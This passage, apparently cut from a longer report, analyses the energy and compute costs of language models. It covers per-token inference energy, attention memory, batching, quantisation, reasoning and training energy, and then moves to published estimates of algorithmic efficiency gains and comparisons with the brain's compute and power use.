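0.21 joules per GB × (*W*/*b* + *k* × *L*),

where *W* is the size of the weights in GB, *b* the number of users, *k* the GB of keys and values per token of context, and *L* the length of the context. The 0.21 is 700 watts divided by 3,350 GB per second. More users shrink the first term but not the second.

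DeepSeek's first model kept about 390 kilobytes in memory for each token of context. A context of 32,000 tokens therefore takes up 12.4 GB, and fetching it adds 2.6 joules to each new token. With 15 users, fetching the weights adds only 1.4 joules. Long contexts also fill the memory, which leaves room for fewer users. Chung and colleagues report that one H100 could handle at most 64 requests at a time when running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Two H100s had room for 2,048, and the larger batch cut the lowest energy per token by 68 per cent.

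Yang and Armour found the same effect within single answers. They let four models write up to 128,000 tokens and compared the first 8,000 tokens of output with the last. Energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9. As the stored keys and values grew, the number of answers in progress fell to between 19 and 37 per cent of its initial level, but the chips still drew 78 to 94 per cent of their initial power.

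Designers can shrink *k* by letting several attention heads, the comparisons that a layer runs side by side, share one set of keys and values. *SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy efficiency of 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on an H100. Falcon-RW 7B, in which every head has its own keys and values, generated 18.8 tokens per joule in replies of 256 tokens but only 2.2 in replies of 4,096, a nearly ninefold drop. Llama 3.2 1B, in which groups of four heads share keys and values, dropped from 121 to 52, a factor of 2.3. The models also differ in size and other ways, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

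### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

A model reads a prompt much more cheaply than it writes, because one fetch of the weights serves many of the prompt's tokens. In the *SweetSpot* study, the researchers tested every combination of prompt and reply lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens, doubling the length each time, with 1,000 requests for each combination. By counting operations and memory traffic, they derived a formula for the energy per token of the reply:

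*E* = *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*n*²/*m* + *θ*₂*n* + *θ*₃*n*/*m* + *θ*₄*m* + *θ*₅/*m*,

where *n* is the length of the prompt and *m* that of the reply. The terms divided by *m* spread the cost of reading the prompt over the reply, and the squared one comes from comparing the prompt's tokens with one another. The terms *θ*₂*n* and *θ*₄*m* are the cost of looking back at the prompt and at the reply so far. A longer reply makes the first group smaller and *θ*₄*m* larger, so energy per token is lowest at

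*m* = √((*θ*₁*n*² + *θ*₃*n* + *θ*₅)/*θ*₄).

The formula fits the measurements with an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for an earlier formula without the squared term and the term in *m*. However, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted the six coefficients separately to each model's 49 combinations. The small error therefore supports the form of the equation, but doesn't show that anyone could predict the energy use of an untested model.

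The least efficient combination, a prompt of 4,096 tokens with a reply of 64, used on average 33 times as much energy per token of reply as the most efficient, a prompt of 64 tokens with a reply of 128 to 256. Little of this energy is wasted, because the model also processes at least 43 times as much text per token of reply: 65 tokens in the least efficient case, compared with at most 1.5 in the most efficient. Cutting long prompts to save energy also removes information the model could use.

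### Fewer weights, fewer bits

For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, *N* counts only the active parameters, which reduces the arithmetic. With a single user, the model also fetches fewer weights. Chung and colleagues compared Qwen 3 32B with a model from the same family with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active. The second model does about a tenth of the arithmetic, but its energy per token was lower by a factor of only 3.56.

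In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chip has to fetch most of the experts. Yang and Armour estimated that two mixture-of-experts models used 27 to 97 per cent of their experts at each step when handling 14 to 131 requests at once. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model used more energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter one, despite having fewer active parameters, because it needed more chips to hold all its experts. An estimate based on active parameters alone can therefore be too low. Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026) likewise found in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* that parameter and FLOP counts can be unreliable guides to energy use.

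Storing weights in fewer bits shrinks *W*. Going from 16 bits to 8 should at best halve the energy used to fetch them. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models that differed only in this respect. The 8-bit versions used 27 per cent less energy, and the median test score fell by only 0.15 points. The saving probably falls short of half because the keys and values, which the chip also has to fetch, don't shrink with the weights.

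Chung and colleagues found that with 8 to 16 requests at a time, models with 8-bit weights used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30 per cent. With 65 to 256 requests, they used less in 11 of 12 comparisons. The simple formula predicts the opposite pattern, because fetching the weights takes the most energy per request in small batches. But the chip also has to convert numbers between formats, and in small batches this extra work outweighed the saving. A better program might remove some of this work. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) reports savings of up to a factor of four for 8-bit weights on short replies, but it compares them with 32-bit weights, which are twice as large as the weights used for comparison in the other two studies.

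### From the chip to the electricity meter

These measurements cover only the chips. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured all the energy that Google's data centres used to answer text prompts in its Gemini assistant. They put the median prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 Wh, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory of their host computers 0.06, machines kept idle for sudden demand 0.02, and cooling and power conversion another 0.02. The total was 1.72 times what the AI chips used. The 0.24 Wh excludes training, the network outside the data centres and the user's own device.

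The first example comes out at about twice Google's figure. Conversational replies averaged 717 tokens in the tests by Chung and colleagues, which at 1.4 joules per token and with Google's factor of 1.72 makes 0.48 Wh per reply. The difference has no obvious explanation, because Google doesn't say how large its models are or how long their replies were. Elsworth and colleagues also cite an estimate by Epoch AI of 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt, which assumes about 100 billion active parameters, and a figure of 0.34 Wh from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who didn't say how it was calculated.

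Google's figure for energy per prompt is a median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total. The researchers ranked Gemini's models by their average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that answered the middle prompt. They chose a median because a small share of prompts, some of them with very long texts, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Calculating how much electricity power stations must supply would require the mean, which the researchers didn't publish.

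### How reasoning multiplies the cost

Long prompts and answers have become common because models now write out their reasoning. Chung and colleagues compared conversation with graduate-level science questions that models answered after reasoning in writing. The science answers averaged 6,988 tokens, about ten times as many as in conversation, and took 25 times as much energy. For Qwen 3 32B, the science answers had 11 times as many tokens, and each token took 2.1 times as much energy because the longer texts left room for only 128 requests at a time instead of 512. Energy per answer therefore rose from 95 joules to 2,192 joules, or 0.6 Wh.

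This comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with that of harder questions. Yang and Armour kept the questions the same. They tested 86 versions of open-weight models on seven sets of problems, including mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, on machines ranging from one consumer graphics card to the server with eight H100s. In 44 cases they compared the same model with reasoning on and off. Turning it on multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points, but eight of the 44 scored lower.

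The factor of 3.7 is probably too low for models whose reasoning has no length limit. The tests cut answers off at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the problem set, and 17 per cent of answers reached the limit with reasoning on. When the researchers raised the limit for four models, scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose by 7 to 25 points, and energy use rose by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. GLM-5.3-Flash needed about 240 times as much energy as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning for each extra point gained from the last doubling of the limit.

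Models with similar abilities differ nearly as much in energy use. Those that solved at least 80 per cent of the AIME problems used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, measured at the chips, though some of this gap comes from different hardware. On a single type of chip, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 on the whole set of tests, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 using about a 27th of the energy. Both are language models, so gaps this large can arise without a new paradigm. The energy use of one language model is therefore weak evidence of how much energy a given level of ability requires.

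### The energy of training

Training uses chips more efficiently than generating text does, because the chip can apply each weight it fetches to thousands of tokens at once. By the 6*N* rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 6×10¹¹ FLOP per training token. At 30 per cent of peak speed, this takes two milliseconds and 1.4 joules, the same as generating a token at 10 per cent of peak speed. The chips would then use 7.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to train on 20 trillion tokens.

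Training also uses energy for more than arithmetic. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) models the energy of a training step as *ε*₁*C* + *ε*₂*M* + *E*₀, where *C* is the number of operations, *M* is the number of bytes moved and *E*₀ is a fixed overhead. Chips that share the work must also exchange results and wait for one another. When developers split each layer of a model across chips, the speed-up levels off at about 9.8 times, according to a curve that Zoubeirou a Mayaki fitted to earlier measurements. Beyond that point, adding chips mostly increases energy use. The paper's own experiments cover only the fine-tuning of BERT models, which are tiny by current standards.

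The best figures for a frontier model are estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh. Epoch AI started from known details about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up. That is 1,260 watts per chip, or 1.8 times the H100's rated power, close to the ratio Google measured when serving users. Using 310 GWh would take about 130 days at a steady 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI says the largest training runs now draw more than that.

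Epoch AI compares the energy used in Grok 4's final training run to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is 77,500 kilowatt-hours per person, so the comparison must include fuel for transport, heating and industry as well as household electricity. AI companies also use many times as much computing on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release as they do on final training runs.

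During reinforcement learning, as in everyday use, the model fetches weights, keys and values for every token it generates. This helps explain why chips work less efficiently in this phase than in pre-training.

### Training compared with years of use

With the numbers above, running a model has taken as much arithmetic as pre-training once the model has generated three tokens per training token. It has taken as much energy after only one, because chips use more energy per operation during generation than during training.

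The 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 would cover about 1.3 trillion of Google's median prompts. A service answering a billion such prompts a day would use that much energy in three and a half years. If each prompt instead led to a reasoning answer like Qwen 3 32B's, with Google's factor of 1.72 applied, it would take about ten months. These figures combine models from three companies, and Grok 4 may well use more energy per answer than either of the others. Still, they suggest that over its working life, a popular model uses more energy answering prompts than its final training run did, while a model with few users may not.

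Published figures all give inference the larger share, but they measure different things. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite an estimate that inference takes up to 90 per cent of a model's energy over its life. According to Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues, Meta reserves 70 per cent of its machine-learning data centres for inference, and Amazon's cloud division says inference can make up 90 per cent of the cost of computing. Yang and Armour cite a 2022 Google paper that attributes about three fifths of the company's machine-learning energy to inference, but that paper predates ChatGPT and covers all kinds of machine learning. An outsider could not work out from any of these figures how a developer of frontier models divides its electricity between users and research.

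### Which costs would a new design remove?

The table gives the energy used to write one token in the example with 100 billion active parameters. The joules don't simply add up, because a chip can calculate while it fetches data.

| Cost | Joules per token | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the active weights | 0.14 at full speed | Any network with this many active weights |
| Fetching the weights | 21 for one user, 1.4 each for 15 users | Any large network that writes token by token, on chips with separate memory |
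| Fetching keys and values | 2.6 at 32,000 tokens of context | The transformer's attention |
| Host computers, idle machines and cooling | About 0.7 for each joule at the chips | Today's data centres |

A recurrent model of the same size would need the same arithmetic and the same weights. The energy this takes depends on the chip. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 in 72 tests on language models. The B200 used less energy in 63 of them, and the median saving across all 72 was 35 per cent. Yang and Armour ran the same models on four kinds of hardware and measured between 0.5 and 2.2 times the energy of their reference chip, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The need for large batches also comes partly from the hardware. A chip that kept the weights next to its arithmetic units could serve a single user with far less than 21 joules per token.

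Of these energy uses, only fetching the keys and values is specific to transformers. With 15 users and a context of 1,000 tokens, it takes 0.08 joules per token, so replacing attention with a memory of fixed size would save about 5 per cent of the energy. At 32,000 tokens, fetching would take 2.6 joules and the replacement would save about 65 per cent, if the model stored as much per token as DeepSeek's first model did. With the compressed storage of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fetching would take only about 0.006 joules at that length, so replacing attention alone would save almost nothing.

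## How much have changes of design cut the compute needed so far?

Replacing only attention often saves little energy per token, but a better design could save much more by reaching the same ability with fewer weights or less training. Researchers use the term "algorithmic efficiency" for how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance.

Researchers measure the gain from a new method by fixing a level of performance, such as a certain loss on a sample of text, and comparing the training compute that the older and newer methods need to reach it. If the older method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the newer one 2×10¹⁹, the gain is a factor of five. A developer can then train an equally good model with a fifth of the compute, or use the full 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model that the older method would need 5×10²⁰ FLOP to match.

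### Two loss curves

For any one method, loss falls with training compute *C* roughly as

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to their results. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the loss above *E* is a straight line sloping downwards. An improvement that changes only *A* moves the line to the left without tilting it, so the newer method needs the same fraction of the older one's compute at every scale. An improvement that raises *α* makes the line steeper, so the saving grows with scale. Setting the losses of an older method (*A*₁, *α*₁) and a newer one (*A*₂, *α*₂) equal gives

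gain = (*A*₁/*A*₂)^(1/*α*₁) × *C*^(*α*₂/*α*₁ − 1),

where *C* is the compute spent on the newer method. If the slopes are equal, the second factor is 1 and scale makes no difference.

Suppose one improvement shifts the line by a factor of five, and another raises *α* from 0.067 to 0.093 but performs the same as the old method at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The table shows how much compute the old method would need to match each one.

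| FLOP spent on the newer method | Old method's FLOP after a shift of level | Old method's FLOP after a change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5×10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁸ | 5×10¹⁸ | 1.5×10¹⁹ |
| 10²¹ | 5×10²¹ | 2.1×10²³ |
| 10²⁴ | 5×10²⁴ | 3.1×10²⁷ |

A researcher who tested both at 10¹⁵ FLOP would keep the first and discard the second, although the second is worth more above about 6×10¹⁶ FLOP.

### LSTMs, transformers and their rivals

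Kaplan and colleagues compared the transformer with an older recurrent design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which was the standard network for language before 2017. At equal size, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, as one would expect of a network with a fixed memory. The exact shape of a transformer hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

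In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models with ten architectures, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, designed by automated search, did well among the smallest models but lost its advantage as they grew. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. Performer, whose attention computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, scaled badly. Its prediction error fell by 2.7 per cent between the second-largest and largest versions tested, while the ordinary transformer's fell by 8.4 per cent over the same step in size.

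All of these models trained for the same number of steps, which may not have been the best use of compute for every design. Performer is an old example of linear attention, and newer linear-attention layers have done well in hybrids with billions of parameters. Still, the results show why a win at one small size is weak evidence for a new architecture.

### A decade of progress in one number

In an early measurement for image recognition, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular models in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44. Epoch AI notes that the result depends on the performance threshold chosen. Progress looks small with an easy threshold, because old methods can reach it with a bit more compute, and larger with a hard one, which may be nearly out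 of their reach.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for language. The researchers fitted 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a formula that relates loss to model size and amount of data, letting effective size and effective data grow exponentially with the year of publication. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

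The 2024 study treats the date as the only cause of progress. Anson Ho, who led it, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it also assumes every laboratory has equally good methods. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that progress might have been up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

### Which innovations produced the gain?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated that compute efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations responsible. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

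| Innovation | Gain in the small transformer |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a better rule for adjusting the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position signals instead of the original ones | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function in the feed-forward networks | 1.17 |
| A simpler kind of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
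| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | Less than 1.05 |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate savings from the changes to normalisation, position signals, feed-forward function and schedule gives a factor of 3.55, but reverting all of them at once showed a gain of only 1.33. The whole set of improvements, starting from an LSTM, gave a factor of 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by generous published estimates for innovations they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The result was about 76, which is 290 times too small.

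They found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so ten times more compute lowers the loss above *E* by 14 per cent for an LSTM and 19 per cent for a transformer. Over the range tested, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the changes made since 2017 mainly lowered the curve and steepened it only slightly.

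The gain from one other change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, also depended on scale. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute at the scales where Kaplan and colleagues had tested it, but more and more as models grew.

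For a model trained with 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these gains:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a transformer;
- 3.7 from dividing compute between size and data as in the Chinchilla study;
- 2.6 from everything else, including mixture-of-experts models.

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold. The remaining factor of nearly 170 appears only with larger training runs. A small developer would have gained less from a decade of better algorithms than from a decade of better chips, which improved about 32-fold by Moore's law.

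### How firm is the extrapolation?

The experiments ended about five orders of magnitude below the compute level of 2023. If the difference between the exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curve fixed at its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers also know much less about scaling LSTMs than about scaling transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two. But the models read only 128 tokens at a time, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used 1,024. LSTMs have most trouble late in a long context, so the short texts probably made them look better than longer ones would have.

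Counting mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold gain may be too conservative. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with scale. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought also calculates that efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with training compute growing as it actually did, but would have improved only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

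The gains at large scale could result from researchers' choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have looked for methods that save more at small scale.

### Data, training recipe and distillation

Better text can save compute without any change to the network. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published model recipes (including both architecture and training settings) from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44,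 which overstates the total, as it did in the tests of single components.

Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, cite comparisons in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. The two studies used different measures. Patel and Han scored models on fairly easy test questions, which favor models trained on text that resembles the test. They also think careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They add that architectural work made larger training runs stable enough to finish, a benefit the factor of 3.7 leaves out. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also attributes most of the gain to data but reports signs that changes of architecture and training are beginning to contribute more.

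The training recipe also includes reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. However, reasoning models use more compute at inference.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. This 33-fold saving excludes the training of BERT, which had to come first. Training both models took 103 per cent of BERT's compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an ability that a model already has, but not the compute needed to reach that ability for the first time.

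### Why the published rates disagree

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that Ho and other researchers, in a follow-up from December 2025, measured progress across many tests and estimated it at a factor of about 6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published the same month by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

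| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, with compute growing as it did historically, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Ho's follow-up of 2025 | Scores on many tests | 6 |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 (range 2 to 50) |
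| MIRI | Catching up with existing abilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

A MIRI researcher used models' scores on an index of ten tests. For each level of the index, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute of any model up to then. The lines implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and about 30,000 a year, though some were based on only two models. The median factor was 16, and a weighted average on a logarithmic scale was 57.

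This measures how fast others catch up to a level somebody has already reached, so it includes distillation and reinforcement learning, which the older studies left out. It also counts some savings that aren't real, since newer developers may tailor their models to the tests, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. A critic commenting on the post suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the figure, but removing them lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic then accepted that 3 was too low a figure for catching up, and predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold within a year.

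The higher rates are therefore useful for judging how soon a second developer could reproduce an ability, while the lower ones are more useful for judging how much a better method helps the leader. None of these rates measures electricity use. FlashAttention, for example, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP.

### Lower unit costs, higher spending

Total spending has risen despite these gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that each year training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold and efficiency has improved two- to sixfold. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 243 in five years, but at fivefold annual growth the compute used in the largest runs rises by a factor of 3,125. *From AGI to ASI* puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at only about 1.5 times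 a year, so the cost of the largest runs must have grown roughly 3.3-fold a year.

Most leading companies used better methods to train stronger models rather than to train last year's models more cheaply, since customers can usually switch to a competitor's better model. The loss curve also leaves room for almost unlimited spending, because with an exponent of 0.093, halving the loss above *E* takes about 1,700 times the compute. Methods that work best at large scale increase the benefit of a large training run. Once models became cheap enough per token, developers could also let them write long chains of reasoning, which used up much of the saving.

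*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from methods that all developers share. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability, so a less efficient developer could save a lot of compute without inventing anything fundamentally new. A more efficient design would lower the electricity that AGI requires, but developers might still use more electricity in total.

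### What this implies for a new design

Replacing the LSTM with the transformer gave the largest gain from architecture in this record. It cut training compute 29-fold as measured, about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, and perhaps 350-fold at the scale of 2023. The saving in use would be smaller. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with *N* parameters takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP to train. If that ratio held for both designs, a 350-fold cut in training compute would make the model about 19 times smaller and cut the FLOP per token by the same factor.

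Gains of this size are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found only one architectural change that large in 11 years of language modelling. In computing generally, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) counts 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improvements to 34 per cent of existing families, with lower rates in later decades. Forecasters should therefore not assume another transformer-sized gain within a few years. But one case is not enough to calculate how often such gains occur, and researchers may have missed designs that look poor in small tests.

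These studies can't set an upper limit on how much compute a change of paradigm could save. The networks in them learned from stored examples, and then their weights stayed fixed. Nobody has measured a loss curve for a system that learns continually or needs as little language as a person does, and text-prediction loss might be the wrong way to compare such a system with an LLM. The size of a gain also depends on the starting point. Compared with LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues' mixture-of-experts transformers seem to become 63 per cent more efficient every year as compute grows. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models show a constant twofold gain and no yearly progress. The 350-fold gain over LSTMs therefore doesn't limit what the next design could gain, or give a reason to expect a similar gain over transformers. Byrnes expects a paradigm that needs far less compute, but the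 evidence for one has to come from outside these studies, and the usual candidate is the human brain.

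## What does the human brain show about the energy intelligence needs?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of the rated power of a single H100 chip. General intelligence is therefore physically possible at 20 watts. The brain doesn't show that silicon chips can be as efficient, or that engineers will learn how to make them so. Even less power might be enough, since evolution had to build the brain from living cells.

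The 20-watt figure is approximate. Stiefel and Coggan give 12 watts in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. Only part of the brain's power goes into processing information. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* cites an energy audit that attributes 0.1 watts to computing in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. But a brain needs a body, and someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses 97 watts, about five times as much as the brain alone, whereas Google's data centres use 1.72 times as much power as their AI chips.

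*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* points out that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer. But the supercomputer may do far more arithmetic than is needed to match the brain's work. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how much arithmetic that work requires.

### How much arithmetic would replace a brain?

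In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he compares this to studying an old steel bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough for a new one. 100,000 bricks might be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

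Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike at a synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The same range also allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires. He expects learning to fit into this range too, partly because many learning processes are slow, but he considers it a major uncertainty.

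The functional method starts from a part of the brain that software can already imitate. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that fully matching people would take 100 times as much, and that image recognition occupies 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. These assumptions, which he describes as "very made-up", imply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

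| Method | What it scales up from | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes crossing synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate for detecting edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina | Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | Image-recognition networks | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ |
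| Limit | The brain's 20 watts and the minimum energy for erasing a bit | At most about 7×10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information, compared with a V100 chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | The same, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. The methods are also less independent than they appear in the table, because each relies on a guess about which details of the brain matter. But the low end of the range may still be too high, since noise and redundancy among neurons suggest that a computer would not need to reproduce every neuron.

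### Is the brain more efficient than a chip?

Dividing these estimates by the brain's 20 watts gives the number of FLOP a computer would need to match one joule of brain activity. A 700-watt chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 1.4×10¹² FLOP per joule.

| FLOP/s needed to replace a brain | FLOP per joule of brain activity | Which is more efficient? | Power for chips at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
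| 10¹³ | 5×10¹¹ | The chip, by a factor of 3 | 7 watts |
| 10¹⁴ | 5×10¹² | The brain, by a factor of 3.5 | 70 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 5×10¹³ | The brain, by a factor of 35 | 700 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 5×10¹⁵ | The brain, by a factor of 3,500 | 70 kilowatts |

Whether the brain or the chip is more energy-efficient depends on the estimate of the brain's computation, and the answer changes at about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. The chip's figures also assume peak speed. If it runs at 10 per cent of that speed while drawing full power, the brain is more efficient in every row and the power in the last column rises tenfold.

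Brains also don't do floating-point arithmetic. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper performs less than one such operation a second, which by that measure would make the brain absurdly inefficient. Stiefel and Coggan warn that FLOP/s may be the wrong measure for a nervous system. The table shows how much work a computer would need to do in the brain's place, which depends on the computer's software. If a programmer found a method that needed a tenth of the arithmetic, the brain's score would fall by a factor of ten without any change in the brain.

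### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks human-level AGI would need very little hardware with the right software. By human-level he means able to invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75 per cent probability that a gaming PC on sale in January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run such an AGI at human speed. He gives an 85 per cent probability that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. These estimates apply about three years after the method becomes widely known, so the first AGI could need much more hardware.

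He starts from Carlsmith's count but thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes a second are better guesses. He allows for up to 10¹⁴ spikes across synapses per second, at one FLOP each, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a generous upper bound. The card can do 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s.

Byrnes considers the bound generous because a programmer who understood the brain's principles could use them without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Software that imitated it perfectly struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, while good-enough imitations ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. He guesses that using the brain's principles directly would reduce the computation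 needed by a factor of perhaps 100, a number he says he offers without justification.

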